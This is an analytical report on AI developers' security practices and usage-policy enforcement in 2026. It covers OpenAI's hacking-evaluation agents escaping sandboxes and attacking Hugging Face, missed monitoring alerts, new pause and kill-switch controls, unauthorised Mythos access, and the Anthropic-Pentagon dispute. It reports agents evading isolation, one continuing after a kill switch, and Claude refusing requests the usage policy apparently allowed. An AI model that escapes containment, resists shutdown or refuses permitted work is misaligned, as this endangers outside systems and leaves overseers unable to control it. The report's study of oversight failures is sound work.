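| Staff follow a rule that has lost its purpose | Rewrite the rule or drop it | The FBI replaced its list of ready-made reasons with a blank box |

Training, which fits less neatly into the table, helps with any gap that comes from misunderstanding. Many of the FBI's early violations came from misunderstanding, and the inspector general thought training had probably reduced them.

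The order of measures matters most where staff work around a control. If a hospital closes the workaround first, doctors who still need the records will look for another, which may be harder to detect. The FBI could close its workarounds directly because staff already had a permitted way to search, and typing a reason takes only a few minutes.

Remedies also differ in how much effort they take to maintain. A default setting stays in place until somebody changes it, but approvals and audits need people every day. During the inspector general's review, the FBI's national security audit unit had three employees and three contractors, and more than a dozen posts were vacant. The legal requirement to audit every search for an American was due to expire by 20 April 2026, although the FBI had said it would keep working with the National Security Division to review all of these searches.

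## Do AI developers keep to their own security rules?

AI developers hold files that a thief could copy and software that can break into other people's computers, much as the CIA's hacking unit did. They mostly write their own security rules. Justice Department lawyers counted how often FBI staff followed their rules, but no outsider has done this for AI developers. The evidence comes from employees who spoke to reporters, the companies' own incident reports and, since 2026, state investigators.

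### What developers have promised

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so many security promises concern the weights. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, proposed five security levels for protecting them. Each level is defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop, from amateurs at level 1, through criminal gangs and insiders at level 3, to a leading state's highest-priority operations at level 5. A developer therefore can't show that it meets a level just by listing its security measures.

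OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, mostly lists safeguards. For unreleased weights, it promises encryption, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as "multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging". Multi-party approval is in effect a two-person rule for files. The framework also says that access is "tightly managed", which could mean that a dozen people can reach the weights or that a thousand can. A news summary, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, adds that models should run in sandboxes (computing environments meant to keep a program away from everything outside them) with restricted outbound connections.

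The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers models used inside the company only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate policy on severe risks, is stricter about unreleased models. Once a model reaches the Critical capability level, OpenAI must have safeguards "during development, irrespective of deployment plans". At the lower level, High, OpenAI promises not to release the model until the risks are low enough.

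OpenAI finds out whether a model is Critical partly by testing it, so a duty that begins only once it has that rating may come too late to protect outsiders from the tests.

A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards the company needs. Senior management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Other developers have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features these policies share, including conditions for halting development, some internal and external oversight, and a process for updating the policy.

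### What employees told reporters

In 2026, months before OpenAI's models attacked another company, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said no new security measures followed. This account comes from a New York Times investigation that September, reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

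The Times saw the messages, so the warnings are well supported, but the claim that nothing changed comes from two anonymous employees. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

According to DT Next's copy of the story, staff also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used for day-to-day safety, and managers dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found, but recognised "a need to move faster".

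Researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. They recalled that OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote back that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. People who expect an angry reply are less likely to report the next flaw they find.

OpenAI staff began complaining about lapses in operational security before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken their concerns to top executives and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

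Their main complaint was about least privilege. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The CIA unit similarly kept most of its hacking tools on its network without dividing them into compartments. OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one holds no model weights. If so, the complaint doesn't apply to the most valuable files, but still applies to many others.

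Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes. Employees often changed the sandboxes to suit their work, and the changes were not always tested for security problems. OpenAI said it now conducts regular reviews, which does not establish how often it did so before.

Five sources can't show how most of OpenAI's staff behaved, but the complaint about the sandboxes is specific, and the events of July 2026 made it look much more serious.

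### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet.

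OpenAI had several chances to notice that the sandbox was failing, according to OpenAI's own technical report:

| Date | What OpenAI staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet against the rules | The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board in early July |
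| 27 June | Responders traced an alert on the research network to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the company did not have to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
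| 19 July | Another alert pointed to the same kind of evaluation | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

Staff had applied the isolation rule, at least in that the agents had no direct internet access. But the isolation had deliberate openings, because some research needed software packages or web pages. OpenAI says these controls balanced security and usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

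There was a bigger gap in monitoring. OpenAI checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it concentrated on models that employees used for coding, not on research runs. The CIA had made a similar choice, monitoring its main office network but not DevLAN. In both organisations, people built or tested hacking tools on the less supervised network.

The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June may not have broken any rule either. OpenAI's plan includes a new framework for which behaviour staff must escalate and how they should respond, which suggests staff had no clear rule for this in June. An engineer who stops a test on her own judgment may delay a release, and she will look foolish if the alert is harmless.

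OpenAI's decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. By then responders knew that an intruder had controlled an internal service, and an earlier alert had connected that service to a hacking evaluation. The agents then used a different flaw that nobody had known about, but OpenAI had just found one unexpected way out of a sandbox and so had good reason to suspect another.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly presents the report as a record of warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes, more mildly, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

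About ten days after the escape, OpenAI discovered that its own tests were responsible, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI by the time OpenAI told it about the tests.

### What OpenAI changed

The most useful change may be that pausing is now the default. Under the rules OpenAI set out in August, its monitoring system pages security and research staff about the most severe alerts at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the evaluation continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. An engineer who pauses a run is now also following instructions, so she has less to fear if the pause turns out to be unnecessary.

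The new rule will probably work only if few alerts are false. Staff who get 20 severe alerts a night will be tempted to clear each one in a minute, much like the Y-12 guards with their false alarms.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which by late October covered every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitoring also covered all internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. For somewhat less capable models, it covered "most workloads".

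OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company now trains its most capable models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. Each model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. Rasmussen's model predicts that managers will press to reduce this kind of overhead as they think less about the events of July, so the coverage would be worth checking again in a year.

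On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days. In July, by contrast, about eleven and a half days passed between the first internet access from the rebuilt service and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation.

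This is a large improvement in detection, though the isolation had failed again. The 15-minute figure covers only an escape that the system caught. According to DT Next's copy of the Times story, a review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected. A fair measure of detection would have to include those cases.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident through the new system and reported that the system would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the engineers had studied that incident closely before they improved the system, an advantage they did not have in September.

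OpenAI needed a separate control for stopping a run. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reported that one agent had kept going after staff activated a "kill switch". OpenAI has since built a central stop control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. Because the control is central, each research team doesn't have to build its own way of shutting a model down, a step that a busy team could skip.

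### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI has disclosed the largest known number of these incidents, but the Times reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta had also revealed cases in which models under test attacked outside systems without the company's knowledge. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A configuration error can mean that the intended barrier was never fully in place, whereas OpenAI's agents got past a barrier that staff had set up. Anthropic later halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

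These counts are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a company that reviews more of its old logs will find more incidents. OpenAI has reviewed millions of model runs since July. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety record, told the Times that OpenAI had very bad security, but that other AI companies were not much better.

In the best-known case at Google, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former software engineer, in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. According to the US indictment, he copied files to a personal account over about a year, starting in 2022. Google had software to detect copying, but his method did not set it off at first.

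The indictment also describes a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023, when Ding was in China. Like the vault log with two signatures, the badge reader worked correctly but recorded a person who was not there. A guard who compared faces with badges could have caught the colleague, as could anyone who compared the badge log with the company's travel records or Ding's login location.

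The case shows that both controls could fail against a determined insider. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary staff, because Ding was a thief and most people who lend a badge are not helping a thief. The colleague may have thought of it as a small favour, like holding a door.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, in another case involving authorised access. The Justice Department accuses him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and the charges remain unproven. A court filing says he used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If this is true, the tool made it much easier to search material that was already open to too many people.

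### Breaking a rule and rewriting it

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic changed this rule openly rather than breaking it. Suppose a developer has promised to stop training a model if it passes a certain hacking test, and the model passes. The developer would break its promise by continuing to train the model, but if it deleted the promise first, an auditor would find full compliance even though outsiders would face the same risk.

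There can be good reasons to rewrite a policy. If a developer pauses alone, a less careful competitor may get ahead, and the pause would then protect nobody. The FBI's exception for marketing emails was also reasonable. But Anthropic removed a limit on its own conduct, so its change deserves closer examination than a minor fix to a paperwork rule.

OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and when early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical. The measures it announced alongside the rewrite were stricter than before, although revising a safety rule just as a model approaches its limit looks suspicious. OpenAI promised stronger monitoring and security for its models in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that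 on 1 September the company confirmed that Astra needed extra safety layers during development as well as at release. The existing framework required this for a Critical model.

An outsider can judge a rewrite of a company's security rules by checking whether the company has since done anything the old version would have prohibited. She needs both versions and the date of each change to do this.

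### Pledges without enforcement

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments in 2025. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On model weight security the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

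The study scored companies on what they had disclosed publicly. A company could therefore score zero despite protecting its weights well, or score highly for controls that its staff ignored. OpenAI ranked first across all eight commitments combined, which is weak evidence about the security of its sandboxes, where it had a lot of trouble a year later.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of security measures can help an attacker. But a developer could leave out those details and still report figures such as how many people can copy the weights, how often they do so, and how many copies were made without a second person's approval.

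The heads or senior executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the latest pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

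Earlier that month Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Such evaluators could learn more than they would from an announced audit, because staff would find it hard to hide their usual practices for months. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the message board in May, or asked on 27 June why the test was still running.

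The evaluators' usefulness will depend on the terms they work under. They would need direct access to the alerts and logs, and the freedom to choose which ones to examine and to publish findings the company dislikes. They would also need protection from dismissal by the company that gave them access.

### Which laws make a framework binding?

Some of these promises are now legal duties:

| Law | Main duty | Who enforces it | Position in late 2026 |
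|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | The state attorney general, who can seek civil penalties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | Takes effect in January 2027 |
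| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must reduce serious risks and secure the models | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 makes a developer's own security framework binding. If the framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, a single approval could be a breach of state law. If it says only that access is "tightly managed", a breach is much harder to prove. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to make the wording vaguer. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

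The EU's AI Act depends less on each company's wording because it sets out the duties itself. A developer can show that it meets these duties by following an official code of practice, and OpenAI uses the public summary of its framework for this purpose.

SB 53 does not require regular outside audits, so enforcement depends largely on incident reports, whistleblowers and whatever the attorney general can find out. The law is easiest to enforce when a developer has promised to do something public, such as posting a document on its website, because anyone can check whether it has done so. Very few people can check who copied a file. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed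 to, including for loss of control over a model.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, while continuing to monitor whether the industry was obeying state law, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta as calling the attack the "predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety.

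The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. Its title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One possible reason is that OpenAI's framework covers internal models only in some cases, and the model behind most of the attack was a prototype the company never meant to release. Unfair competition law also covers misleading statements made outside the framework.

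No court had ruled on these allegations by late November, and at least one detail is open to dispute. The complaint says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after hearing about the attack from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert from its own monitoring tool on 19 July started the investigation, and an exchange with Hugging Face the next day helped to confirm the link.

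The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Times had counted about a dozen incidents, but in a narrower group of cases that included attacks on outside organisations. Neither number gives a rate without the total number of tests. If OpenAI ran two million tests, 80 losses of control would be one in 25,000. Even a rate that low would not make them harmless, since a single one led to the attack on Hugging Face.

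Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversees it. President Trump, by contrast, prefers to let the companies regulate themselves, and in 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

The California case could answer some questions that the public record leaves open. The state complains that OpenAI has so far responded to its subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages. If a judge orders the company to hand over its internal policies, the state's lawyers could check whether any policy required staff to stop the evaluation on 27 June.

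## Do access limits and usage policies bind the people who use an AI model?

OpenAI can discipline an engineer who ignores its security rules, because it employs her and owns the systems she works on. It has much less power over its customers, most of whom it doesn't know. How well a developer can enforce its usage policy, the terms that customers agree to, depends largely on where the model runs. The developer can read what people ask if the model runs on its own servers. It sees less when people use the model through a partner or reseller, and nothing when they download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

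### From accepting the terms to losing the account

Suppose a man wants an AI model to help him break into a hospital's computers, and the model runs on the developer's servers. The usage policy prohibits this. The developer has several chances to stop him, and each can fail:

| Step | What the developer can see | Where enforcement stops |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | That he clicked "agree" | He may not have read them or may not care |
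| Identity check | An email address, a payment card or sometimes an identity document | A borrowed or stolen account passes |
| Automated filter | The text of his requests and the model's answers | He can disguise the task or split it into harmless-looking parts |
| Log | What the account asked for, and when | Some business customers have terms under which the developer keeps no logs |
| Human review | The conversations that the filter flags | Reviewers can't check whether his story is true |
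| Suspension | That the account has stopped | He can open another or use a different company's model |
| Appeal | His explanation | Only people who think it worth the trouble will appeal |

In 2026 Anthropic told a federal court that the public version of Claude, its main AI model, has three layers of protection. The company trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity as it happens, and has users agree to a usage policy. Only the training is certain to remain in place when somebody else runs the model.

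Filters have to be very accurate, because most requests are harmless. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations a day with a model, and one in 10,000 breaks the policy. A filter that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would flag about 9,000 violations and 100,000 harmless conversations. Only about 8% of its alerts would be for actual violations. If the developer suspended every flagged account, it would punish about 11 innocent people for each guilty one. If reviewers checked the alerts first and could handle 5,000 a day, they would read less than 5% of them.

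Reading a conversation doesn't always show whether the user has a legitimate purpose either. A consultant hired to test a hospital's defences would ask much the same questions as a man who wants to rob it. If both are blocked, the consultant can appeal and show her contract. The man will probably open a new account instead, since that is quicker. If few appeals succeed, the developer may be making few mistakes, or people with a good case may have given up.

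Deleting logs protects confidential business data but limits what the developer can detect. A filter can still block a single request. Without logs, however, nobody can review a month of requests and notice that 20 of them, each harmless on its own, together amount to a break-in.

Usage policies are also harder to enforce when a model is resold. If a company builds a chatbot on the model and sells it to 10,000 people, the developer may see only one account. The company knows its customers, but it earns money from them, which gives it a reason not to enforce the rules. If the developer suspends the account to stop one customer who broke the rules, the other 9,999 also lose access.

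### What the number of banned accounts leaves out

Developers publish reports on the misuse they catch, typically counting banned accounts or describing selected cases. These reports are evidence that enforcement happens, but they can't show what share of violations it catches. A developer that bans 100,000 accounts in six months has caught 80% of the offenders if there were 125,000, and 2% if there were five million.

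A rise in bans is just as ambiguous. The filter may have improved, more people may be breaking the rules, or the same few spammers may be opening a new account after each ban.

To estimate the share of violations its filter misses, a developer could have people read a random sample of conversations, then check how many of the violations they found were also flagged by the filter. If the reviewers found 500 violations and the filter had flagged 100 of them, it would be catching about 20%. The true figure would be lower if the reviewers also missed the subtler violations. But if only one conversation in 10,000 contained a violation, they would have to read about five million to find 500, so this method is practical only for common violations.

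For rarer violations, the developer could hire testers to break the policy from ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who review alerts. If the developer stopped 60 of 200 testers, its detection rate for the methods they used would be about 30%, which would be much more useful to know than another count of bans.

The revenue a developer gives up to enforce its terms is also evidence of how seriously it takes them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The company reported this figure itself during a dispute with the Pentagon, when it had good reason to stress its loyalty. The figure also doesn't show whether any of these firms regained access through a reseller.

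### The Mythos Preview case

Some models are too dangerous for a developer to rely on catching misuse after it happens. In a restricted release, the developer makes such a model available only to selected people or organisations. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them.

Anthropic offered Mythos, through Project Glasswing, to organisations that could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The project had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

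On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private online forum that collects information about unreleased AI models, and one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. They reportedly got in by using this person's credentials and working out where to find the model, partly from details leaked in a data breach at another company (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026).

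Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source but also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had found no sign that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

A week later, California's cybersecurity centre issued a bulletin, CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). It says Anthropic had reported revoking the access and had no other concerns about access control. The bulletin gives the number of outsiders as three but takes this from public reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation. The evidence for each claim therefore varies:

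| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Outsiders could use Mythos through a vendor | Bloomberg saw a demonstration, and Anthropic later reported revoking the access |
| They had used it since the day of the announcement | Bloomberg's source, with screenshots |
| They did not use it for hacking | Bloomberg's source |
| They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source |
| The access did not spread beyond the vendor | Anthropic's statement |

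Going by Bloomberg's report, the contractor did much the same as hospital staff who lend a colleague their login, so a log would record only the use of a valid account.

The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so as not to attract attention. A filter designed to detect attacks would not flag an unauthorised user who asked only harmless questions. To catch that user, the developer or its vendor would have to check who was using the account, for example by noticing that one contractor seemed to be logged in from three cities.

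According to The Next Web, the outsiders exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of the vendor. This fits the reported facts better than the view of Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company and told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture". His claim goes slightly too far, because the outsiders apparently needed a working login, which is a technical control.

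*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief of another company, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. If 2,500 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of sharing it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 92%.

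But the reported leak came through a contractor that evaluated models, not through one of the partners testing their own systems, so a shorter list of partners would not have prevented it. Limiting each contractor to the models it was evaluating might have, although it is unclear whether this contractor was supposed to be working on Mythos. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. This is a guess, though a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit a contractor.

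The public learned about the access from a news report two weeks after it began, and in its first statement Anthropic said it had been told about the access. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic's monitoring had not found it first.

### Anthropic against the Defense Department

The outsiders who used Mythos had little bargaining power, and Anthropic could revoke their access. A government department is much harder to control. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rejected two of Anthropic's restrictions.

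US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor. From March 2025 the Defense Department had a special version, Claude Gov. Its terms dropped some civilian restrictions but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department did not object at first, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

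In autumn 2025 the department began pressing Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic eventually agreed, except for the two uses that Claude Gov's terms prohibited. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on the 27th to drop the exceptions, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies like the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

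Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and that AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. It said it did not want to run military operations and would help the department move to another supplier if they couldn't agree.

The department argued that elected leaders and their officials should decide which lawful operations to carry out. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in court. Its lawyer Joel Thayer said a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", but he accepted that the government can't escape judicial review just by citing national security.

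The department also had a practical complaint. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Unlike a hospital's emergency override, a phone call works only if somebody answers and agrees, which could take too long during an attack. If Michael's account is accurate, the objection was reasonable, though it doesn't by itself justify blacklisting the company.

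### What the courts decided

The department designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The record, as set out in press reports and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, is as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March | San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, including one of the designations |
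| 8 April | Washington, D.C. | An appeals court declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin ruled the designation before her unlawful |
| 25 September | Washington, D.C. | The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Washington, D.C. | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

According to press reports quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. In her March ruling, she had pointed out that the department could stop using Claude if it disliked the terms.

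The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law in the Washington case covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. The Washington court therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant harm. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

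Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

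The different laws explain much of the split between the courts, but not their different views of the government's motives. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, whereas the Washington majority thought the department had excluded the company for refusing its terms. The department may have had both motives. Its wish for a supplier that set no restrictions can explain why it stopped buying Claude, but not why the president told every other agency to stop as well.

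### Could Anthropic have detected a violation?

Even if the department had accepted the two restrictions, Anthropic would have had trouble finding out whether the department followed them. The company told the appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Other contractors run the classified systems, which have no connection to the internet.

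Anthropic made this point to show that it couldn't sabotage the military's models. The government's lawyer had admitted in March that he knew of no evidence that the company could change a model without the department's consent. But the same facts mean Anthropic's filters, logs, reviewers and suspensions don't reach these systems. The company would have had to rely on the department's word and Claude's training to refuse certain requests.

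The training had some effect. PJ Media, a partisan outlet that favoured the government's side, reports that the appeals court record describes Claude refusing requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. None of these is obviously mass surveillance or autonomous warfare. If the usage policy allowed these requests, Claude was stricter than the policy, and the department had a fair complaint about reliability.

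The Washington majority treated these built-in restrictions as part of the risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and the contract permitted. On a classified network, a supplier can enforce its terms without the customer's help only by training the model to refuse, and that training can now be grounds for excluding the supplier.

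The department's inspector general could also check compliance. The department could keep the logs, and the inspector general's cleared staff could compare them with the terms, so Anthropic would not need to see any secrets or approve any operation. But the Signal case showed that the inspector general depends on what the secretary's office agrees to hand over.

### Did the terms hold?

Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the department as a customer. The September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though other federal agencies may still buy it.

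The department could also turn to other suppliers. Built In reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift all guardrails on their models for government users in unclassified settings. A restriction is much harder to enforce when the customer can get the same service elsewhere without it.

Removing Claude took time. The military used it to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This doesn't show that anyone broke the terms, because they permitted uses such as intelligence analysis and planning. But if someone had crossed one of Anthropic's two lines, the company probably wouldn't have known.

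Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. They argued that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their worry seems realistic, especially for smaller suppliers. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, and it went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion. A company that depended on defence work might have given in before the deadline.

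On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. That list is broader than the two exceptions in the court record, so he may have meant Anthropic's standard terms, which are stricter than those it offered the department. He also said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war or supply chain work.

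Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit for a new hearing in its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to the hearing because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

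### When anyone can download the model

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up even the limited control it has when the model runs on a classified network. Users can run the model on their own computers, retrain it to refuse nothing, and pass it on to others. The developer's usage policy is then only a set of licence terms.

Many open models come with no restrictions on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 307 of 500 leading open models (61.4%) had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Licences that meet the official definition of open source can't exclude any field of use, so using one of these models for something dangerous doesn't breach its licence, though it may be illegal. About 21% of the models had restrictions on use, either in the licence or in a separate policy.

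These restrictions rarely survive when somebody builds on the model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from datasets to models, and from models to the software repositories that use them. The figures for the second stage show how often the repository kept the same kind of licence terms as the model:

| Kind of licence on the model | Repositories that kept its terms |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
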